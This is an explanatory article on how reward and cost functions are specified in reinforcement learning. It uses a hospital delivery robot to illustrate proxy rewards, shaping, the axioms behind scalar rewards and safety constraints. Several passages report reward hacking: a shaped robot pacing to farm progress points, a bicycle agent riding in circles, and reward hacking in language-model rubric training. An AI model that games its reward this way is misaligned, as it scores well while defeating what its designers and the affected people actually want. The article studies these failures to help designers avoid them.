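# Defining rewards and costs in reinforcement learning: why specification is hard, how it fails, and the parallel with quantifying risk

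## Rewards, costs and what the designer wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, to run the cooling of data centres and to tune the language models behind chatbots. The learning algorithm does not check whether a high reward corresponds to anything that anybody wanted. A person or team has to decide what the reward measures, a job called reward design or reward specification. Engineers who plan the motions of robots or control industrial plants do the same job, but they write down a cost and minimise it. Safety researchers also write down costs, but often mean something else by the word.

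The learner is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent is in some state, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what can happen next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function determines this number from the state, the action and the new state. A policy gives the probability that the agent will choose each action in each state. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process.

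What the agent learns to maximise is the total reward over a run, called the return, so a good policy may accept a poor reward now for a better one later. Many problems also discount the future, which means multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Since both the environment and the policy can involve chance, the quantity to maximise is an average, the expected return of a policy π:

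$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

r_t is the reward at step *t*, and the average is over everything that could happen if the agent followed π. For tasks that always end, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum. Nobody can observe J directly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that one observes the outcomes of particular runs, and the mean return over many runs is an unbiased estimate of J.

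### A delivery robot and its first reward

Take a robot that carries medicines and blood samples around a hospital. Its state includes its position and speed, what its sensors pick up in the corridor, its battery charge and the ward it is heading for. Its actions are to steer, speed up, slow down or wait. A run begins when a nurse loads the robot and ends when the load arrives, or after ten minutes if it does not. A designer in a hurry might write this reward:

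- 10 points when the load reaches the right ward
- minus 0.1 points for every second until then

Without discounting, a run of 60 seconds has a return of 10 − 6 = 4, and a run of 40 seconds has a return of 6. If the 40-second run was quick because the robot cut through a group of visitors and knocked over a patient's drip stand, its return is still 6. The reward counts only two attributes (measurable aspects of an outcome), arrival and time. Nothing else that happens in the corridor affects the return, so training will push the robot towards the faster run.

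The discount factor also affects what the agent is trained to do. Suppose the designer removes the time penalty and sets γ to 0.99 per second. Ten points after 60 seconds now count for about 5.5, and ten points after 40 seconds for about 6.7, so the robot still has an incentive to finish sooner. The length of a time step and the conditions that end a run affect training too, so Knox and colleagues ask researchers to publish all three along with the reward function.

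### Four things that people call the objective

In the hospital, the true objective is what the designer or the people affected want from the robot. It should deliver medicines while they are still useful, avoid hurting or frightening anyone, leave room for beds to pass, and not need nurses to free it when it gets stuck in the lift. No document lists all of these requirements, and people would think of some only after the robot had failed to meet them.

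The hospital judges a finished policy by a metric. It might run the robot for a month and count the deliveries that arrived within ten minutes and the incident reports that staff filed. The metric scores and ranks policies, and Knox and colleagues stress that different metrics generally produce different rankings and different winners. The metric can be slow and expensive because the hospital uses it only a few times. It is also a stand-in for the true objective, since a month without incident reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were too busy to file any.

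The training reward is harder to define because a computer has to calculate it at every step, perhaps millions of times and often in a simulator, where there are no nurses to file incident reports. So the designer replaces "incident report" with something a simulator can detect, such as contact between the robot's bumper and a moving object. A reward that stands in for the true objective is called a proxy reward. Differences between the proxy and the true objective make specification gaming, or reward hacking, possible, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

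Designers often add a shaping reward to guide learning. Early in training the robot moves more or less at random and rarely reaches a ward, so it almost never receives the ten points. Rewarding progress is an obvious remedy, but it is easy to get wrong. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, uses a grid of cells in which an agent has to reach a goal cell in the shortest average time. A reward of −1 for every step before the goal fits this purpose, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. Another candidate gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return then counts steps towards the goal, so the agent can keep collecting reward by repeatedly stepping away and coming back, and reaching the goal would stop it from collecting more.

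The hospital robot would run into the same trouble. If it earned an extra point for each metre it got closer to the ward and moved at one metre per second, a straight trip down a 40-metre corridor would earn 40 points for progress and 10 for arrival, minus 4 for time, for a total of 46. Pacing back and forth until the ten-minute limit would earn 300 points for progress, minus 60 for time, for a total of 240, without delivering any medicine. Some shaping methods are guaranteed to leave the set of best policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance, but a bonus chosen only because it seemed helpful has no such guarantee.

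Knox recommends writing the reward that measures outcomes first, adding any shaping reward as a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. A designer who did this with the pacing robot would see the shaped return climb while the outcome return stayed low. According to the same slides, most reinforcement learning problems have a single reward function with the shaping already mixed in. This makes it hard for anyone, including the designer a few months later, to tell which terms describe what the hospital wants and which were added only to guide learning.

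### Where language models get their rewards

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the text it writes next, so no physical measurement supplies a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training on human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. To give human feedback, people typically compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses such comparisons for questions with no ground truth to check an answer against. Verifiable rewards come from automatic tests, which compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a program against unit tests.

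A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In the version that Plesner and colleagues use, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other medicines and −4 for naming a dose without knowing the patient's weight. An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. A person or a model had to choose these weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the final score as a proxy objective for training.

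Developers also mix these sources. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and checks written in code. The code can check length, keywords and formatting, but not whether the text is true or the reasoning is sound. Plesner and colleagues point out that even when a test can establish whether an answer is right, developers still have to decide what else to reward and by how much.

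### Two meanings of "cost"

Several fields study how to choose actions in sequence, and each has its own words for the score. The table draws on a comparison by Knox and colleagues. A dash means the field has no standard term of its own at that level.

| Field | Score for one step | Score for one run | Score for a policy | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | reward | return | expected return | maximise |
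| Motion planning and control theory | cost | cost | cost | minimise |
| Utility theory | – | utility | expected utility | maximise |
| Evolutionary computing | – | – | fitness | maximise |
| Optimisation | – | – | objective | either |

The matches are close but not exact. For example, fitness may be the mean over a fixed sample of runs, while expected return is the average over all possible runs.

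The terms of reinforcement learning translate directly into those of control. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists equivalents for readers who know only one of the fields: an agent is a controller, an action is a control, the environment is the system, and the reward of a stage is the opposite of its cost. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, define the Markov decision process with a cost for each state-action pair and look for the policy with the lowest expected discounted total cost. They note that the two literatures use different symbols for the same objects.

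A control engineer would therefore give the hospital robot a cost of 0.1 for each second and −10 for arrival, and minimize the total. The best policy is the same as before and makes the same mistakes, because toppling a drip stand still has a cost of zero. In this first sense of "cost", costs are trivially as hard to define as rewards, because anyone who could write the right cost could write the right reward by changing the sign.

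Changing the sign is harmless, but adding a constant can change which run scores highest. Suppose a designer adds 0.2 to the robot's reward for every second, so that a penalty of 0.1 becomes a gain of 0.1. The 60-second run now returns 16 and the 40-second run 14, so the robot does better by taking longer. Knox's condition for a safe shift is that all possible runs from each state have the same length. A robot that stops when it arrives doesn't meet this condition, because its runs can vary in length. The notation of Reiter and colleagues also allows an infinite cost, which can rule out an action altogether. Ordinary reward functions have finite values, so they have no direct equivalent.

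In constrained reinforcement learning, "cost" instead means a second number that the agent receives at every step, alongside the reward. The designer sets a limit on the expected total cost, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return within that limit. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the reward measures how well the agent does the task, and the cost measures safety. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), the cost is never negative, so later good behaviour does not cancel an earlier harm.

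The hospital could leave the robot's reward as it is, record a cost of 1 whenever the robot touches a person, and limit the average cost to 0.01 per run, or one contact per hundred deliveries. A penalty, by contrast, is a negative term in the reward function. If the robot loses 5 points per contact and 0.1 points per second, hitting someone leaves its total reward unchanged when doing so saves 50 seconds. Saving time can't make up for exceeding the limit on a separate cost.

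Here, changing the sign of one signal does not produce the other. The robot's reward contains information about deliveries and its cost contains information about contacts, so a proof that the reward is hard to write would prove nothing about the cost. The cost may even be easier to write, because contact is a narrow event that a sensor can detect, and the designer no longer has to say how many seconds a bruise is worth. But somebody still has to decide whether a brushed sleeve counts the same as a broken hip, whether frightening a patient without touching them counts at all, and why the limit is 0.01 rather than 0.001. These decisions look much like the ones that made the reward difficult. So in this second sense, the parallel between costs and rewards needs an argument, and it may hold for some harms and fail for others.

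## What a reward function can express

The hospital robot's first reward left out most of what the hospital wanted. A more careful designer could keep adding terms, such as ones for contact, noise and blocked doorways, but this can only succeed if some reward function matches the true objective. Whether such a function exists is a separate question from whether anyone could find it, and researchers have largely settled the first question with proofs.

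Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the total reward an agent can expect to receive over time, where each reward is a scalar, meaning a single number rather than a list. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

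What a reward function can express depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is just one policy with a fixed action for each state, a suitable reward always exists: one that gives 1 for the chosen action and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, regard this version as rather trivial. A designer who could list the right action for every situation would not need a learning algorithm. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies it does find. A robot that arrives late is better than one that makes a single mistake and runs someone over, but the 1-or-0 reward may rank the second robot higher because it departs from the chosen actions less often. Most of the theory therefore treats a goal as a ranking of policies and looks for a reward that reproduces it.

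### The axioms behind a single number

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent someone's preferences between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply their result to histories, meaning everything that an agent observes and does. Let A, B and C be gambles over histories, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The four axioms are:

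- Completeness: for any A and B, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some p from 0 to 1 makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. This p is the indifference point.

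A ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* under which the higher-ranked gamble always has the higher expected utility. Multiplying *u* by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so a utility of 7 means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and the preferences they stand for to its meaning.

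Transitivity is a mild requirement for one person, but a group can easily violate it. Suppose surgery ranks three routes for the robot A, B, C, maternity ranks them B, C, A, and the pharmacy ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same point to reward models trained on pooled human comparisons. The differences in reward around such a loop must add up to zero, but matching the majorities would require all three to be positive, so no scalar reward fits them.

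The utility function scores whole histories, but a learning agent needs a reward at each step. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, Bowling and colleagues can define it as the change in utility at each step. These changes add up to the utility of the whole history. A standard reward function, called Markov, depends only on the latest state, action and new state. It exists only if the preferences also satisfy a condition on time.

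Bowling and colleagues call this fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be one step of experience, and let t·A mean that *t* happens first and A follows. For every step there must be a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all A and B:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The sign ∼ means indifference. In terms of utility, the condition is easier to read:

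$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

When γ(t) is between 0 and 1, an earlier step can make the choice between A and B matter less, but it can't reverse which one is preferred. Suppose a ward manager would accept one light bump to save a minute, but not a second bump in the same run. Before the first bump, the manager prefers the quick route with a bump, and afterwards the slow route without one. No such γ(t) can represent this change, because it would have to flip the sign of the difference in utility.

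The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount γ for which u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where *h* is the rest of the history. The reward is unique except for its scale. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward from the preferences, and formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. So the reward hypothesis, for Markov rewards, is true of exactly those goals that satisfy the five axioms.

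### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked directly for tasks that fail. They considered three ways in which a designer might define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
- a partial ordering of policies, which might mark some as excellent and some as dangerous and leave the rest unranked
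- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions

For each kind, they proved that there is a task and a finite environment for which no Markov reward works.

In one example, the state is the agent's cell in a grid, and the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left and always right. No reward function defined on cells and moves can make these four policies better than all the others. A cell's coordinates don't record how the agent got there, so a step up from a given cell earns the same reward whether the agent was already going up or has just turned.

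A smaller case is adapted from another of their examples. Suppose the hospital robot repeatedly passes two junctions in turn and can keep left or right at each. The hospital wants it to keep left at one and right at the other, but doesn't mind which. Let a_L and a_R be the total discounted rewards for keeping left and right at the first junction, and b_L and b_R the same for the second. The two acceptable policies have returns a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L, and the two unacceptable ones have a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

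To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in tiny environments show little about how often this happens with tasks that people care about, but they show that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived cases. For any finite environment and task of these kinds, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It also shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

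Bowling and colleagues reject some of the counterexamples. In one, the reward would have to distinguish two policies that behave identically because they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They accept that the preference in the two-junction example is real, and trace the failure to their fifth axiom.

Skalse and Abate studied tasks that designers are more likely to want. If a designer has several reward functions and a rule for combining them into a ranking of policies, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only when the rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes judging a policy by its worst score across those reward functions and, except in degenerate cases, maximising one score while keeping another above a threshold.

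Skalse and Abate's most widely applicable result concerns risk. Most people would rather have a certain 5 points than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution with a concave utility function, which flattens as the total rises so that each extra point adds less. With a square root, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer cannot build the same caution into a second Markov reward whose return is such a function of the first's. Under that condition, two Markov rewards that rank all possible trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so the function relating them must be a straight line. This rules out all the standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic).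 The condition excludes little, because practitioners typically set the discount factor at 0.9 or above.

Instructions about what the agent must remain able to do cause a different problem. "Always be able to get back to your charger" requires the robot to keep the charger within reach, whether or not it ever goes back. In one known building, the designer could list the states from which the robot cannot reach the charger and penalise them, but this list would be wrong in another building. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in all environments, except where the dependence on the environment makes no real difference.

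### Adding history to the state

Many of these failures disappear if the state includes more of the past. In the grid, the designer can add the direction of the last move to the state and reward the agent for repeating it. At the two junctions, adding the robot's last choice is enough. For the cautious agent, the designer can add a running total of points and reward each increase in the total's square root. Taking the total from 0 to 4 then earns 2, and taking it from 4 to 9 earns 1, so the agent's rewards over a run add up to the square root of its points. With discounting, the state also needs to include the time. Risk measures that score the whole distribution of losses generally violate independence too, so adding a running total alone is not enough to express them as an expected return.

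A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and sets the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment in which a reward machine can induce a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can.

Remembering everything is impractical. If the hospital robot chooses among four actions every second for ten minutes, there are 4^600 possible sequences of actions, or about 10^361, before counting anything it observes. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over full histories are a reasonable target for learning, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory might not be able to compute them. A short summary of the past is much more practical. Adding the last direction of travel, for instance, multiplies the number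 of grid states by only about four. But somebody has to choose the summary, which requires knowing which parts of the past matter. A designer would think to add a bump counter only after realising that a second bump is worse than the first.

### Never, whatever the delivery is worth

Suppose the hospital tells the designer that the robot must never injure a patient, however valuable the delivery. Let A be a delivery in 40 seconds, B a delivery in 60 seconds and C an injury. The hospital prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some probability p for which a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. If p is 1, the gamble is the same as A, which is better than B. If p is even slightly below 1, the gamble carries some chance of injury, so the instruction makes it worse than B. No value of p makes the two equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava,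 Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) turns this kind of instruction into an axiom called Safety First and shows that it contradicts continuity.

A calculation shows what goes wrong when a designer puts a price on injury. With the robot's original reward, the 40-second run returns 6 and the 60-second run returns 4. If a run with an injury returns −K, the gamble and the slower run are equally good when

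$$6p-K(1-p)=4, \quad\text{so}\quad 1-p=\frac{2}{K+6}$$

With an injury penalty of K = 1,994, the robot will accept any chance of injury below one in a thousand to save 20 seconds. With K = 1,999,994, it will accept any chance below one in a million. A higher penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero, so in general no finite penalty gives avoiding injury strict priority over saving time.

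Vector rewards can express an infinitely bad outcome. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences which satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, except possibly continuity, still have a utility function. Its values may be lists of numbers, compared like words in a dictionary, with later entries used only to break ties in earlier ones. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough for one infinitely bad outcome. In the hospital example, the first would be minus the probability of injury and the second would be the expected utility of the run if nobody is hurt. The same researchers also prove that finite, discounted problems of this kind have a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as problems with ordinary rewards do.

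A large finite penalty can sometimes produce the same behaviour as strict priority. A known environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so any two that differ in their probability of injury differ by at least some minimum amount. If the penalty is large enough for that minimum difference to outweigh anything the robot could gain elsewhere, the best policy under the penalty is also the best under strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. However, no finite penalty reproduces the whole ranking of policies, because policies that choose at random can have arbitrarily close probabilities of injury.

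The penalty can fail even for the best policy if the robot can choose any speed and the risk of injury falls smoothly to zero as it slows down. Under any finite penalty, some small risk is then worth taking to arrive. Under strict priority the robot stays parked, because any movement carries some chance of hitting someone. That is a serious objection to the instruction, particularly if a patient is waiting for the blood. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priorities suit only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon. A hospital that says "never" may mean that an injury should carry a very large penalty, or that the risk should stay below some limit.

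A limit can also violate the axioms. Suppose the hospital allows an average of 0.01 contacts per run. A careful policy has no contacts and a return of 4, while a fast one averages 0.015 contacts and has a return of 6. The hospital prefers the careful policy because the fast one exceeds the limit. If the robot instead tosses a coin before each run to choose between the two policies, it averages 0.0075 contacts, which is within the limit, and a return of 5, so the hospital prefers the coin toss to the careful policy. This violates independence, which implies that mixing a worse policy into a better one should not improve it. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained Markov decision processes can violate independence, and another to show that they can violate continuity. This can be read as a criticism of limits or as evidence that the axioms exclude some reasonable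 goals.

### The dispute over scalar reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a more ambitious proposal, that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. The paper distinguishes this proposal from the reward hypothesis, although Sutton was one of its authors. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. The paper's best evidence from machines is AlphaZero, a program that received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and still learned openings, tactics and long-range strategy in Go. The paper adds that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and risk-averse utilities.

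In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that a single reward number may be enough for Go and for some abilities, including imitation. They object that animals and useful machines have to balance several objectives, and that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for gentleness, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. With weights that sum to 1, the third policy always gets 4 and the better of the other two gets at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise. However, a coin toss between the two extremes would average 5 on both objectives, so the objection matters most when every run has to be balanced.

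Silver and colleagues appear to contradict Skalse and Abate on risk aversion, but both claims can be true because the papers make different assumptions. Silver and colleagues let the environment produce the reward from the agent's whole history, whereas Skalse and Abate allow it to depend only on the current state and action.

Biology does not settle whether a single number can represent every drive. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the value of food rises with hunger and that no single signal in the brain seems to cover every drive. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that many drives can fit into one number, because the state can include hunger and other context. The paper describes constrained goals, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget, as the harder case.

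Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical case for vectors that holds whether or not a correct scalar exists. If the scores stay separate, people can change the trade-off later without retraining the agent, and can see which trade-off led to a bad outcome. They argue that separate scores are usually easier to write than one number that covers everything, and warn that an agent relentlessly maximising one simple reward could be dangerous. But separate scores only help if somebody has thought of the right ones.

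## Why complex tasks are hard to write as rewards

Even if the hospital's wishes satisfy every axiom in the last section, so that a correct reward for the delivery robot exists, somebody still has to find it. Most researchers never have to do this, because they test their algorithms on benchmarks that come with a reward. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is a major factor in whether a real application succeeds.

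Writing a reward for a complex task is hard for at least five reasons. Each has its own remedies, so a designer who has dealt with one may still run into another.

### Attributes left out

An outcome has many attributes, and leaving one out of the reward has the same effect as deciding that it doesn't matter. The hospital robot's first reward leaves out the condition of the load, just as it leaves out toppled drip stands, but rough handling can burst the cells in a blood sample and make it useless for some tests. If braking hard at the corners saves three seconds, the robot gains 0.3 points and loses none for ruined samples, so training will push it to brake hard, even though the designer never decided that ruined samples were acceptable.

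*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write rewards, describes a simulated care robot that went wrong in this way while learning to scratch a patient's itch. One trained policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's standard reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences, but a policy could ignore those preferences and still score well on the standard reward.

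A reward doesn't have to include every attribute, though. Many attributes are correlated, so a robot that keeps away from patients will also avoid most of their drip stands. Others are safe to leave out because the robot gains nothing by changing them. Repainting the walls, for example, wouldn't get the medicine there any sooner. An omission does harm when the agent can score higher by sacrificing the missing attribute, and a later section covers a theorem on how bad the harm can be. To know which omissions are safe, the designer has to predict what the robot will discover it can do.

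### Exchange rates that nobody has stated

Even with a complete list of attributes, the designer has to add them up, which means deciding how much of one is worth how much of another. No hospital has a policy on how many seconds of delay are worth one startled visitor, and the staff may never have considered the question.

Rewards for walking robots give an example of such exchange rates. For three four-legged robots, *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists a weight of 1.5 for moving at the commanded speed, −2 for vertical movement, −0.0002 for joint torque and −0.00000025 for joint acceleration. Part of this range only reflects the units, since squared torques are large numbers, but the weights still determine how much of one quantity offsets another. Perfect speed tracking earns 1.5 points per step, which offsets the penalty for 1.5/0.0002 = 7,500 squared newton-metres of torque, and a customer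 is unlikely to ask for that rate.

Small changes in these weights can have large effects. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an AI agent that tuned the reward of a four-legged robot over many rounds of training. Stability penalties improved the robot's speed tracking up to a weight of −10 and ruined it at −12. When the agent raised the tracking weights, the total reward rose to 174.1 but the tracking got worse. A larger weight makes the total larger for the same behaviour, so totals under different weights can't show which reward is better.

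Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, isolated this difficulty by giving 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, the features of a reward and asking them only for the weights. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags, and its reward is a weighted sum of eight features. The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. The researchers then trained agents on the resulting rewards.

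Five participants saw only the return that their weights gave to each clip. Their rewards produced landings on the pad 20% of the time on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. If that error is across participants, one person's reward worked almost always and the other four almost never did. The other six participants also saw a score for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices, and their rewards averaged 63%. The groups are small, but 20% is a poor result for people who do this professionally. The task also took a lot of work, with participants adjusting their weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it.

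One reply is that approximate weights are often good enough. Suppose the robot's fast route saves 20 seconds, worth 2 points, but has a 1 in 10 chance of bumping into someone. Any penalty above 20 points per bump makes the slow route better on average, so penalties of 25 and 2,500 lead to the same choice. People also give a rough idea of how they weigh speed against safety whenever they decide whether to hurry. The hospital could ask its nurses to choose between pairs of imaginary deliveries and estimate the weights from their answers, so the nurses wouldn't have to state the weights themselves.

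### People who disagree

The answers would depend on whom the hospital asked, and when. At three in the morning, a patient near the lift wants the robot to move slowly and quietly, while a nurse waiting for insulin wants it to hurry. The same nurse may not care about a minute's delay on a calm afternoon. A fixed penalty for delay can't suit all these people and situations, and the last section showed that a majority vote may not produce a consistent ranking.

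People seem to agree more about whether a robot completed its task than about whether it did so properly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated clips of trained policies for completion and for naturalness, meaning how closely the behaviour matched their expectations of how to do the task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They were also less sure when judging a robot arm, with high confidence in 60% of their naturalness ratings when it handled objects and 47% when it helped a patient.

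Two raters are too few to show how much nurses and patients would disagree, and the same study found nearly unanimous ratings of the worst behaviour. When simulated humanoids flailed instead of walking or crawling, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. A designer may therefore be able to rule out bad behaviour without settling finer points of taste.

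Designers can handle some of the variation by including the time of day and the urgency of the load in the state, so that the reward can penalize noise more at night and delay more when a patient needs insulin. Where people still disagree, somebody has to decide, just as the hospital already decides how its porters should behave. The problem is then as much about who has the authority to decide as about how to design the reward. However, a written reward forces the hospital to settle conflicts that porters would otherwise handle case by case.

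### Situations that nobody foresaw

Suppose the designer chose the penalty of 25 points after watching the robot take the slow route in the busy corridor. In a quieter corridor, the fast route still saves 20 seconds but has only a 1 in 100 chance of a bump. The expected penalty is now 0.25 points and the time saved is worth 2, so the robot takes the fast route. If the hospital wants the slow route there too because the people in that corridor are frail, the penalty should have been above 200. The designer could not have learned this by watching the busy corridor, because penalties of 25 and 250 produce the same behaviour there.

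Some situations require an entirely different objective. During a fire alarm, the robot should get out of the way and stay there, but it still loses 0.1 points for every second it waits. A porter would know what to do without being told, because porters know what fires are and why people run from them, whereas the robot has only what it learned in training.

Because designers don't expect to foresee everything, they train a policy, watch what it does, correct the reward and train again. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking successes, constraint violations and each component of the reward, because a policy can earn a high total and still fail the task. The same approach is common with language models. The research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training environments for those labs. Reward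 hacking was among their main concerns, and preventing it took extensive iteration on environments and tasks. Iteration can fix the failures that designers notice. Its success with other failures depends on how varied the tests are and on whether designers can tell a good reward from one that happened to work.

### Success too rare to learn from

A designer who knows exactly what they want, and can measure it, may still be unable to write a reward that a robot can learn from. Suppose the hospital cares only that the load arrives, and gives the robot ten points when it does and nothing otherwise. The route has 20 junctions with two exits each, and any wrong turn leads to a dead end. A robot that chooses at random will arrive about once in a million runs (2^20). All the other runs return zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking them. Adding the penalty for time doesn't help,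 because every failed run lasts ten minutes and loses the same 60 points.

A reward that gives feedback only rarely is called sparse, and one that gives it frequently is called dense. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off between them: a reward that matches the designer's intent may be too hard to learn from, while one that is easy to learn from may produce behavior the designer didn't intend. In robotics, a signal that only records whether the robot completed the task often matches the intent but is too hard to learn from.

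This fifth difficulty, though, is with learning rather than with saying what one wants. AlphaZero mastered Go from only wins and losses, helped by every game ending in one or the other. Better exploration, human demonstrations or more computing power can each make a sparse reward workable, so progress in these areas could make this difficulty much smaller without changing the other four. In the meantime, designers usually add a shaping reward, which often creates a new problem.

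### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so they gave the agent extra reward for riding towards it. In their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They had not punished it for riding away from the goal, so it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

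Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give two similar cases. A bicycle-riding agent rewarded for staying upright can earn more from those rewards than from reaching its goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do better by circling. A football robot rewarded for getting the ball can likewise earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring. According to the slides, rebalancing the rewards could help but is tricky in practice.

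Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. The bonus for moving from *s* to a new state *s′* is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

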